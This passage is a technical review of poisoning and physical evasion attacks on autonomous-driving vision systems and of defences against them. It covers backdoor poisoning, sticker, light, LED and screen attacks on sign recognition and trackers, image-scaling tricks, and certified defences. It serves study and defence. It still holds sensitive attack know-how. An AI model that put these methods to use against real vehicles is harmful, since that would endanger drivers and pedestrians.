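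A vision-language model can also check labels. In *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two text prompts for each class, one to match images that belong to the class and one to act as a threshold. If a picture labelled "truck" has a similarity of 0.31 to the first prompt and 0.27 to the second, the program keeps the picture. If the second similarity is higher, the program treats the label as wrong. The threshold therefore differs from image to image, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance how many labels are wrong.

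Wei and colleagues replaced 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100 at random. Their method kept 97.91% of the correctly labelled images, and 98.75% of the images it kept were correctly labelled. A simpler check, which accepted a label only if the vision-language model chose the same one, let through fewer errors but discarded over a third of the correct labels.

### Random mistakes and deliberate ones

Both of these label checks address accidental mistakes. *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data* (Müller, 2022) treats such mistakes as a separate problem from deliberate poisoning. One of its methods looks for labels that are wrong through negligence or because an attacker changed them at random. Others deal with an attacker who picks particular images or labels to do the most damage.

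In Wei and colleagues' experiment, about 20,000 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-100 were wrong. Going by the reported percentages, roughly 370 of these went undetected when the errors were random. In another test with the same share of wrong labels, the errors depended on the content of the image, as real mistakes usually do, and about 1,800 went undetected. Errors that suit the image are harder to find, and an attacker can introduce them deliberately.

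Even 370 wrong labels is a lot for a poisoning attack. The label-only attack of Jha and colleagues needed only 300 among 50,000 images to plant a backdoor that worked 95% of the time with corner patches. However, the two numbers come from different data sets, and a test on random errors can't show whether a check would remove a larger or smaller share of an attacker's labels.

A proper test of a defence uses an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of that defence. Neither Bhaskar and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tested any attacks. Carlini and the ImageBind researchers did, but none of the attacks were built to avoid Carlini's training-dynamics test or the ImageBind researchers' detector. Their high detection rates therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or doesn't react to it.

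### One million frames

When poisoned frames are rare, even a filter that catches most of them can flag far more clean frames than poisoned ones, regardless of the attacker's skill. Suppose a collection of one million frames contains 1,000 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean frames. It flags 900 poisoned frames and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged frames are poisoned.

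The false-positive rate matters more here than the detection rate. A filter with the detection and false-positive rates from Carlini's test after a failed attack would catch all 1,000 poisoned frames but also flag 999 clean ones, so only about half of the flagged frames would be poisoned. Most published tests don't reveal this problem because they use a much higher proportion of poisoned data than a real collection would contain. For example, the test sets for the ImageBind detector were half normal and half altered.

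The developer could delete all 50,850 frames, which would remove 5% of the data, but the false alarms are unlikely to be a random sample. Filters that remove unusual images will tend to remove night scenes, odd vehicles and damaged signs, which are the frames a driving system most needs.

The alternative is to review these frames by hand. At ten seconds a frame, 50,850 frames take about 141 hours, whereas the whole collection would take almost 2,800. Carlini recommends this kind of partial review and notes that reviewers can answer an easy question, such as whether a picture looks anything like a dog, instead of which of 100 breeds it shows. He sees no sense in reviewing everything, since people who look at every image might as well label it, and would then be doing the work that automatic labels save.

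Ordinary labelling errors make the review harder. If the automatic labeller is wrong on 3% of frames, the collection contains about 30,000 accidental errors. Even a perfect check for wrong labels would flag all of these along with the attacker's. The work is still worthwhile, because a reviewer can correct a label without knowing why it is wrong.

Clean-label poison causes the opposite problem. The filter may flag an image of a horse with a faint grid on it, and the reviewer then puts it back because it is correctly labelled "horse". Reviewers would need instructions to look for strange patterns as well as wrong labels, and some patterns are too faint to see. Attackers can also target the choice of frames to review. Müller found a weakness in active learning, in which the model selects the images that people should label.

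Finally, the filter in the example misses 100 poisoned frames. Whether that is enough for an attack to succeed depends on the attack. Carlini's attack spreads a label along a path of blended images, and gaps in the path can stop it, so removing 90% of the images would probably defeat the attack. Backdoors in models trained on captioned web images may need very few poisoned examples. Ishmam and Thomas (2024), in *Semantic Shield*, cite an attack that succeeded with three poisoned examples out of three million, and argue that a filter that misses a few may not protect such a model.

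### Does augmentation remove the poison?

A developer can also try to weaken the poison without finding it. One attractive option is augmentation, which means training on altered or artificially generated versions of the data, because many developers already use it. The distortions in FixMatch destroyed small triggers and some kinds of noise, but attackers responded with triggers that cover the whole image or appear in every corner.

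In one experiment on LiDAR-style data, augmentation made the effects of poisoning worse. Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, trained a classifier to distinguish two classes of 3D shapes. They poisoned up to 40% of the training files in one class by randomly deleting half of the points in each file, but left the labels correct.

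In one version of the experiment, Lazrag and colleagues trained the classifier directly on these files. In the other, they first trained a generative model on the files, then trained the classifier on the shapes it produced. They had reason to hope this would help, since a generative model tends to reproduce the most common features of its data, and those should be clean. The table shows the increase in missed objects of the poisoned class, as a percentage of all test shapes.

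| Poisoned files | Original shapes | Generated shapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 12 |
| 40% | 5.8 | 17.6 |

Only half of the 600 test shapes belonged to the poisoned class, so the last row means that the classifier missed about 35 more of those 300 shapes in one case and 106 more in the other, roughly tripling the effect of the poison. Lazrag and colleagues suggest that the generative model made the damage worse instead of diluting it.

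The result is a useful warning, but it applies narrowly. The shapes came from computer-aided design files, not from a laser scanner on a road. The attack was crude, and its poisoning rate of 10% to 40% is at least 100 times the 0.1% that Carlini used. Generated shapes replaced the originals in only one class, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell generated shapes from original ones. If so, worse generated shapes would lead to more missed objects even if nothing like a poison had spread. The experiment provides little evidence about ordinary flips and crops, and it did not include a backdoor.

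Lazrag and colleagues also estimated how the errors would affect a car's decisions. At 40% poisoning, the estimated impact rose from 4% to 13%. These percentages are much weaker evidence than the measured error rates because they come from a diagram of dependencies in which the researchers set some of the probabilities by hand.

### Repairing a poisoned model

A developer who suspects that a finished model was poisoned can fine-tune it, which means training it further on clean data, in the hope of removing the behaviour the attacker introduced. Fine-pruning first removes neurons whose activity looks suspicious and then fine-tunes what remains. The 2026 comparison describes fine-pruning as less effective on very large models and on deeply embedded backdoors.

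Carlini objects that fine-tuning offers no guarantee and works best with plenty of clean data, which someone who chose to train on unlabelled images probably doesn't have. A pipeline like that of Yang and colleagues, in which people label about 5% of the images, at least has a small hand-labelled set to fine-tune on. But if that set comes from the same cars as the rest, it can contain correctly labelled images with a trigger, and fine-tuning on those would reinforce the backdoor.

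Other defences change the training itself. Semantic Shield protects models that learn from images with captions. A language model lists the details that each caption implies, such as paws or sharp teeth for an animal. The vision model then learns to match these details to parts of the image and to largely ignore parts that match none of them. Training also gives less weight to images whose parts match their captions poorly overall.

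Ishmam and Thomas report that this defence protects better than earlier ones against a range of existing attacks. They reason that a trigger patch covers a paw in one picture and teeth in another, so the model can't connect it with any one detail. A sticker that always sits on the red face of a stop sign might be more consistent. They also assume the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or settings.

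### A vote with a proof

Developers don't need to guess what an attacker will do next if they can prove a limit on the damage. One approach, differentially private training, limits how much any single image can change the model. According to Carlini, its protection weakens exponentially as the number of poisoned images grows, so it stops only attacks that use a handful of them.

A vote among separately trained models gives a simpler guarantee:

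1. A fixed rule, based only on the content of an image, assigns it to one of many groups.
2. The developer trains one model on each group.
3. At inference, every model votes, and the class with the most votes wins.

An image that the attacker adds lands in a single group and can affect only that group's model. At worst, the model switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. If the classes have n₁ and n₂ votes and the attacker has added m images, the winner stays the same as long as

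n₁ − n₂ > 2m

Suppose 250 models classify a sign, with 160 votes for "stop sign", 60 for "speed limit" and 30 for other classes. The lead is 100 votes, so no set of 49 added images could have changed the answer. This guarantee requires the developer to fix the random choices in training, so that an untouched group always produces the same model. Altering an existing image can affect two groups, because the new version may be assigned to a different one, and this halves the number of changes that the vote can withstand.

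This defence is certified, meaning there is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. It holds against adaptive attacks, but the limit is low. To withstand 1,000 added frames, the lead must exceed 2,000 votes. That requires at least 2,001 models, all agreeing, and splitting one million frames among them would leave each with about 500. Training on so few frames would badly reduce accuracy. Bhaskar and colleagues' score dropped from 46.61% to 38.34% when they reduced the training images to only 60%. A detector also outputs boxes, so the developer would need a rule for deciding when two models have voted for the same object.

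Semi-supervised training can leave too few labelled images to split among the models. Withstanding the 50 poisoned images in Carlini's attack on CIFAR-10 takes at least 101 models, so 40 labelled images can't provide one for each. But if the developer trusts the labelled images, every model can use all 40, because the proof only has to account for data that the attacker might control.

The proof still holds if the automatic labeller is a fixed teacher that has never trained on the suspect images, because the label it gives to one image doesn't depend on the others. But if the developer fine-tunes the teacher on images from the same collection, or lets the models in different groups share pseudo-labels, one poisoned image could change labels in every group, and the inequality would then guarantee nothing, even if the vote were unanimous.

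## How does evasion work outside the laboratory?

Clean training data doesn't stop evasion, because the attacker acts after the model has been trained. In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker could set individual pixels in an image file. On a road, the attacker can change only the scene, and a passing car's camera photographs it perhaps 30 times a second, each time from a slightly different place.

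Distance alone rules out many attacks that work on image files. An object's width in the picture is its real width multiplied by the camera's focal length (in pixels) and divided by the distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 cm wide covers 75 pixels from 10 metres away but only 15 from 50 metres. A detail 2 cm wide shrinks from two pixels to less than half a pixel and blurs into its surroundings. This blurring removes faint noise that gives each pixel its own value.

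The viewing angle, sunlight and shade also change the image. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and cameras adjust the exposure, sharpen edges and compress the image. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attack that worked across a sequence of digital images but failed on most of the sequence in the physical world. It also cites a later attack that succeeded 72% of the time against a car driving at 30 km/h.

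### Averaging over many views

Attackers usually deal with these changes through expectation over transformation, a method that Jia and colleagues trace to a 2017 paper by Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok. The attacker simulates many viewing conditions and looks for one pattern that works across them:

maximise E[ L(θ, t(x + δ), y) ] over all δ in S, with t drawn from T

The loss L, the parameters θ and the change δ are the same as in the attack on pixels. T is a collection of transformations, such as shrinking, tilting or darkening the picture. t is one of these transformations, and E is the average over all of them. The set S now allows large changes, but only inside the area of the sticker. At each step, the program applies a few random transformations, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern.

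An invented example shows what the average rewards. The numbers are the losses that three patterns cause at three distances.

| Pattern | 10 m | 20 m | 40 m | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

A loss of 0.1 means the model gives the correct class a probability of 90%, and a loss of 1.8 means 17%. It makes sense that the search ranks B above A, but it also ranks C above both, although C works only at 10 metres. An attack can therefore have a high average loss and still fail at most distances, which matters if the car needs to recognise a sign only once.

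The method also covers only the conditions the attacker simulates. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) designed camouflage for cars in the CARLA simulator, printed it on film and wrapped it around a 1:18 scale model car. The camouflage succeeded in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the type of detector. These rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes didn't match the real ones.

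### What the attacker has to touch

The attacker then has to get the pattern in front of the camera. Ways of doing this differ in what the attacker must touch, see or know.

| Method | Must touch | Must see or know | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch on a sign or car | the object | the directions from which cameras approach | people can notice and remove it |
| Poster or screen by the road | only the attacker's own property | the same | it has to look harmless |
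| Translucent sticker on the lens | the victim's camera | nothing about the route | it is out of focus and can't follow an object |
| Projected or reflected light | nothing of the victim's | the surface and the camera's position during the attack | other light can wash it out |

A sticker on the lens is too close to the camera to be in focus and appears as a soft blotch, so the attacker can choose its colour and position but can't draw fine detail. The blotch covers the same part of every frame, much like a universal perturbation. If the car is collecting training data, the blotch would also appear in every frame the automatic labeller receives.

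An attack that uses only light leaves no object on the sign to find later. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier labelled it 80 km/h. Another attack, GhostStripe, uses flickering LEDs. Many cameras record a picture row by row, so the flicker gives different rows different colours and leaves stripes that people at the scene don't see. A third attack uses reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day and light up in the car's own headlights.

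*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) placed a 30 cm wide rotating display with infrared LEDs in front of real stop and 30 km/h signs. People can't see infrared light, but some cameras record it. At distances of 5 to 20 metres, the attack on the speed limit sign had a high success rate in most tests. Both classifiers read that sign correctly in every picture when the LEDs were off, so the errors were caused by the light and not by the display blocking the sign.

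### Why one fooled frame may not matter

If a patch makes a detector miss the car ahead in one frame, the planning software may still receive a list of objects that includes the car, because a tracker processes the detections first. The tracker links detections of the same object across frames and uses the object's speed to predict its next position.

Trackers also compensate for brief detection errors. In the design that Jia and colleagues studied, a new track starts only after the detector finds an object in H consecutive frames, and it ends only after R frames without a match. At 30 frames a second, the recommended settings were H = 6 and R = 60. The tracker therefore ignores a false object that appears for less than 0.2 seconds, and it keeps tracking a real object that the detector misses for almost two seconds.

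An attacker who wants to erase an object must fool the detector in 60 consecutive frames. Jia and colleagues conclude that this takes a success rate of over 98%, since 59 out of 60 is 98.3%. The true requirement may be higher. If each frame were an independent trial with a 98.3% chance of success, the attacker would fool the detector in all 60 frames in only about 36% of attempts. However, successes tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike.

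Their own attack moves the object instead of erasing it:

1. A patch on the back of a car removes the detector's box around the car and creates a similar box slightly to one side.
2. The false box still overlaps the predicted position, so the tracker accepts it as the same car.
3. The tracker updates the car's speed to fit the sideways jump.
4. When the attack stops, the correct box returns, but the predicted position has moved too far away to match it.

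For example, if the car's box is 100 pixels wide and the tracker accepts an intersection over union of at least 0.5, the attacker can move the box sideways by 33 pixels. The old and new boxes then share 67 of the 133 pixels they span, which is just over half. At 30 frames a second, a jump of 33 pixels in one frame corresponds to a speed of 990 pixels a second. The tracker adopts only part of this speed because it also gives weight to its earlier estimate.

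This attack can make a parked car seem to pull out into the road, and the false track can last two seconds. It can also make a car directly ahead seem to move aside. With the recommended settings, the tracker then takes 0.2 seconds to start a new track for the real car, and a vehicle driving at 50 km/h covers almost three metres in that time.

When the attack fooled the detector for three consecutive frames, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, against at most 25% for an attack that only hid the object. When it fooled the detector for a single frame, it succeeded 30% or 50% of the time, depending on how much weight the tracker gave new detections. Jia and colleagues used 20 clips, selected by hand from 100 random ones, and tested one detector, YOLOv3, on digital images only.

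The figure of nearly 100% also assumes that the patch has already fooled the detector in all three frames. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that the 2019 evaluation set the false boxes by hand. When Ma, Wang and colleagues generated patches with the method in the 2019 paper's appendix, the attack succeeded about 21% of the time on digital images and never in the physical world. Qi Alfred Chen is an author of both papers, so this is not simply a rival's account, although researchers often report weak results for the method they want to replace.

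### Moving a track in the physical world

*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) describes AttrackZone, an attack that uses projected light against a different type of tracker, the Siamese tracker. A Siamese tracker follows one chosen object by comparing its appearance with the next frame, which produces a heat map of where the object probably is. AttrackZone projects patterns onto nearby roads, walls or vehicles to shift the heat map towards a place the attacker chooses. The attacker needs a view similar to the victim camera's and a three-dimensional map of the surfaces that can be projected onto.

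AttrackZone achieved its goal in 92% of digital and physical tests combined, and took 0.3 to 3 seconds on average. The attack succeeded in 95.5% of cases on recorded video and 91.1% in simulation. In the real world, its success rate averaged 89% when the researchers computed the patterns in advance. The average fell to 80.8% when they computed the patterns during the drive, because their laptop could then update the pattern only about 2.5 times a second.

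The real-world trials consisted of only nine prepared attacks and five to 11 live ones for each tracker used to compute the patterns. The street tests took place at night, but ambient light, such as that from tail lights, still caused half the failures of the prepared attacks. Driving systems usually follow many objects at once, so success against a single-object tracker is weak evidence that the attacks would work on them.

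ControlLoc is another attack on trackers that follow many objects. Ma and colleagues mounted a 32-inch screen on the back of a car and played an ordinary advertisement with four altered frames. One frame shifts the car's bounding box and the other three hide the car. The attacker must know the detector's parameters and the tracker's matching rules, but nothing else about the tracker.

On recorded clips, ControlLoc succeeded 98.1% of the time across four detectors and four trackers. The researchers then filmed the screen from a moving vehicle, taking five videos in each of 72 combinations of angle, light and background, and ran them through Baidu Apollo's detector and tracker. The success rate averaged 79% and was highest in cloudy conditions, at 87%, because sunlight made the screen look dim and darkness made it glare.

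Success here means that the tracker lost the real object, not that a car crashed. To estimate the effect on driving, Ma and colleagues fed the displaced tracks into Apollo in a simulator. They report collisions in 72.5% of cases and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3% in their abstract, but 72.1% and 82.9% in their detailed results. The attack clearly affected the simulated car, but the 96.3% figure for emergency stops is doubtful.

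An attacker may be able to fool a vision system by movement alone, without altering the picture. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) made trackers confuse two people this way. The attacker hurries up behind the target and then stops abruptly. Because the tracker's predictions are based on steady movement, it predicts that the attacker will be where the target is, and may give the target the attacker's identity number.

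In simulation, with computed paths, the attack worked every time against the tracker it was designed for and 45% to 93% of the time against five others. In real tests, where people followed a simple rule of thumb, it worked in 0% to 45% of attempts. The trackers also confused people who crossed paths in 0% to 20% of cases without an attack, so the attack's effect is smaller than its success rate. The attack failed against one of the six trackers, StrongSORT, in five of the six real-world conditions.

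These attacks could also affect automatic labels, because some labelling pipelines use tracking to link boxes and fill gaps. Swapping two people's identities would do little harm to labels that only name a class. A displaced track could put a "car" box on empty road for many frames, and checking for consistency between frames might preserve the error. This is an inference, since all these researchers attacked finished systems.

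### What happened in production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its altered speed limit signs consistently fooled the system in real driving conditions, but a test of one system is weak evidence about others.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 by reproducing three published attacks that hide a sign from the detector. Carmakers keep their systems secret, so they computed each attack pattern on two public detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars. They placed stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park and drove towards them at 5 mph on sunny afternoons.

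Of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Three runs are too few to judge any single combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight, but 28 such failures together are much stronger evidence.

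Wang and colleagues suspect that memory is part of the reason. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars responded as if the sign were still there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must keep the car from ever detecting it, whereas a false sign needs to be detected only once.

If the attack has a probability p of working at each of n independent moments, the chances are

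hiding a sign: pⁿ

adding a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, the attacker hides a real sign in about 3% of attempts and adds a false one in about 97%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker knew the model.

However, memory doesn't explain which cars resisted the attacks. The one car without it withstood all six, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The low speed may also have made the sign harder to hide. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but under four seconds at 50 km/h, so the cameras had many more chances to detect the sign than they would have on a normal road.

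A more recent attack, DiffSign, adds false signs instead. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to design pictures that people see as logos or graffiti but a detector recognises as traffic signs. An attacker could print one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. The attack succeeded 83.3% of the time on average across different distances, angles and lighting conditions. The researchers report a 97% success rate against the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands.

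The 6.67% figure is for hiding signs and the 97% figure is for adding them, which memory makes easier. The cars may also have been different, so the rise should not be read as a year's progress in attacks. Qi Alfred Chen is an author of both papers, as well as of ControlLoc and the 2019 tracking attack, so tests by an unconnected group would add a good deal to the evidence.

A false sign on the dashboard also doesn't mean the car will brake. In a simulation of the whole driving system, DiffSign always caused an unnecessary emergency stop, while the older attacks never did. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector fail more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete system. It also cites road-surface patches that did affect driving, making a lane-centring system leave its lane before a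 driver could react.

### A different picture after resizing

Most models work at a fixed image size, so a program shrinks each camera frame first. An image-scaling attack uses this step to hide one picture inside another. For example, a person who opens the full-size file sees a stop sign, but the model receives a shrunken version that shows a speed limit sign.

This is possible because simple resizing methods ignore most of the pixels. Shrinking a frame from 1,920 × 1,080 pixels to 640 × 360 reduces each side to a third, so nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, keeps only one pixel in nine. An attacker who changes only the pixels it keeps controls the model's entire input and leaves eight-ninths of the original image unchanged.

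To make the changes as faint as possible, the attacker solves

minimise ‖δ‖² so that every pixel of scale(x + δ) is within ε of z

where x is the original picture, z is the one the model should receive and scale is the resizing program. The attacker has to know the resizing method and the final size. Methods that average all nine pixels make the attack much harder to hide, because the attacker must then change far more of the file.

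An image file that shows a person one picture and the model another is a form of evasion when used at inference. In a training set, the same file poisons the data, because a reviewer would approve the label "stop sign" while the model learns from a picture of a speed limit sign. Both attacks require exact control of the pixels, so a poster in the street won't work, and heavy compression after the attacker alters the file could destroy the hidden picture.

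Automatic labelling makes another attack possible, because the teacher and student may use different image sizes, as in Yang and colleagues' SAM 3 pipeline. Suppose the teacher's program keeps every second pixel in each direction and the student's keeps every third, starting from the same corner. Only a quarter of the student's pixels would also be in the teacher's image. An attacker could change the other three-quarters without altering the teacher's input. The teacher would correctly label the stop sign, and the student would learn that label from a largely different picture. This follows from the arithmetic, but better resizing methods would weaken or prevent the attack.

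### Does a student inherit its teacher's weaknesses?

If patterns that fool a downloadable teacher also fool its student, keeping the student secret offers little protection.

It is reasonable to expect the student to inherit some of the teacher's vulnerability to evasion, because it learns to reproduce the teacher's answers on the same images and so may come to rely on the same features. Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial noise contains real features of the wrong class, which a second model could also respond to. AttrackZone's patterns also transferred well between Siamese trackers, though these were closely related models and not a teacher and its student.

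A student usually has a different design from its teacher and often works at a lower resolution, which can remove fine patterns. In work by Jha and colleagues, a backdoored teacher hardly passed on its backdoor to a student trained on clean images. This result is only a limited guide to natural weaknesses, which, unlike backdoors, may come from features in every ordinary photograph.

One recent experiment suggests that sign classifiers are more robust when trained with the help of a vision-language model. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested four such classifiers on photographs, taken from four distances, of a real 35 mph sign with two printed bars stuck over about 19% of its surface. They read the sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 of 16 for the same designs trained without the vision-language model.

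The 16 cases come from one sign at four distances, so they are far from independent, and the longest distance was only 4.6 metres. The researchers also computed the bars on other models, not on the classifiers they tested, and left attacks with direct access to those classifiers for future work. Their method may pass on more of the teacher's knowledge than a class name and a bounding box would, so the benefit might not carry over to a student trained only on pseudo-labels.

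To test directly whether a small detector inherits its teacher's weakness, researchers could compute patches on the teacher and try them on two copies of the detector, one trained on the teacher's labels and the other on human labels for the same images. If the patches fooled the first copy more often, it would have inherited the weakness through the labels. If they fooled both equally often, the cause would more likely be the images or the detector's design, and replacing the automatic labels with human ones wouldn't help.

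## Which defences against evasion hold?

Some defences against evasion are certified, meaning they are proven to work against changes within set limits, but most stickers and screens on a real road exceed those limits. Others withstand larger changes in tests but offer no guarantee against an attacker who studies how they work. All of them reduce accuracy, take extra time or do both.

### Training on the worst case

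In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on adversarial examples with correct labels. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker's search for the worst change δ inside the training itself:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ]

The inner part is that search, and the outer part adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the error found by the search. In practice, the program runs projected gradient descent on every batch and then trains the model on the altered images. With ten attack steps, each training step takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one, so a model that normally trains in a day needs about eleven days. The finished model runs at normal speed.

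*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, the newest from 2024, with ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the most robust model in each test. The attacked figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The last column shows the average number of percentage points of accuracy on unattacked images that the adversarially trained models in that test lost, compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The "total change" is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

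| Images | Permitted change | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 levels per pixel | 93.6 | 75.3 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | total change of 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 levels per pixel | 75.1 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 levels per pixel | 78.8 | 62.1 | 8.5 |

The losses are approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related design and the ordinary models were trained with different recipes. The ImageNet figure is more reliable because all 30 of its comparisons use the same design.

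Whether this loss is worth accepting depends partly on how often attacks happen. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 46.7% under attack, while their ordinary counterparts averaged about 81.6% on unaltered images. If an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, adversarial training raises overall accuracy only when more than about 15% of all images are attacks. A developer may still choose it when attacks are rarer, because missing one stop sign can do more harm than misidentifying the breeds of many dogs.

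The limit on pixel changes is a bigger problem for road use. A black sticker on a white sign changes pixels by nearly 255 levels, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained against changes of 4 or 8 levels to withstand it. Developers can train on patches instead, but they have to guess which patches attackers will use.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for any classifier. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and returns the class that the model predicts most often. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines the result as

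g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c

where f is the original model and the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A small change to the image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. The standard formula for how large a change the vote withstands, as *Position* (2025) gives it, is

r = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

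Here p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning class, and p₂ is an upper bound on that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. No total change smaller than r can change which class wins the vote.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and the program has established that at least 90% of noisy copies give "stop sign" and at most 10% give "speed limit". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so r = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The proof is sound, but this radius is too small to cover a sticker that turns one pixel from black to white. That changes each of the pixel's three colour values by 1, a total change of √3, or about 1.73. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the proof only covers changes to each value of less than half a level out of 255.

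A larger radius takes many more copies, because the program can only estimate the probabilities by sampling. If 100 copies all agree, p₁ is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence. p₂ is then at most 0.067, which gives a radius of 0.75. A radius of 1.9 takes 100,000 copies that all agree. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) instead calculates how noise spreads through a simplified version of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certification nearly ten times as fast.

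Smoothing also needs a model that can classify noisy images. In that paper's comparison, an older method certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images against changes that add up to 0.5 over all pixel values, and 29.2% at 3.0. When the model wasn't trained on noisy images, the method certified only about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Even with such training, smoothing seriously lowers accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures, as Zhou, Wei and colleagues note in *MRCert* (2026).

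The title of *Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and the one-pixel example is a fair illustration of why.

### Covering the patch

Certified patch defences use a limit that suits stickers better. The attacker may change pixels in any way, but only inside one small square, which can be anywhere in the image. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, covers parts of the picture with blank masks, arranged so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is:

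1. The program classifies the image once with each mask. If all the predictions agree, it returns that class.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn.
3. If one of these minority predictions stays the same whatever the second mask hides, the program returns it. Otherwise it returns the majority class.

An image is certified if the model classifies the clean version correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, the mask that hides it produces the same picture as it would on the clean image, so the model still predicts the correct class with that mask and any second one. A wrong minority prediction can't pass step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct class.

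Saxena, Verma and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image (*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, 2026). An image is certified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two of the 36 masks (36 × 37 / 2). Ordinary classifiers achieved this for only 1.7% to 4.8% of images. A single mask over the centre can hide the digits that distinguish the speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80.

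Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on signs covered by pairs of masks, choosing central masks more often. This raised certified accuracy, which holds for any patch within the limit, to 60.0% for the larger of their two networks. Accuracy on unaltered signs was 93.7% with the defence and 99.2% for an ordinary classifier without it. When they added adversarial patches to the signs, the defended network classified 85.7% correctly, but they had computed those patches against the undefended network.

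That limit allows only one small patch, about 12 cm wide on a 75 cm sign that fills the picture. The two printed bars in the previous section's sign experiment covered about 19% of the sign's surface. The study is also small, with 2,000 test images and one training run per setting, and it tested only digital patches.

Processing time is another obstacle. The small detector of Yang and colleagues runs 188 times a second. At that speed, the 36 single masks take about 0.2 seconds and all 666 combinations take 3.5 seconds, unless the hardware processes several at once.

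PatchCleanser does better on ordinary photographs, where the important details are less concentrated. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a vision transformer with PatchCleanser certified 66.4% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 1% of the image, and 59.0% against a patch covering 3%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only about one percentage point, from 84.8% to 83.8% with the 3% patch.

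Lyu and colleagues report 74.0% for the 3% patch with their own method, which needs only one round of masks. This figure calls for more caution because their theorems concern where the masks must go and how many the defence needs, but the result also depends on the final vote. If every possible patch lies under exactly six masks and the predictions disagree, the program returns the class that appears exactly six times. An attacker could apparently defeat this rule with a patch that leaves a seventh prediction correct, because the program then falls back on the majority, which may be wrong.

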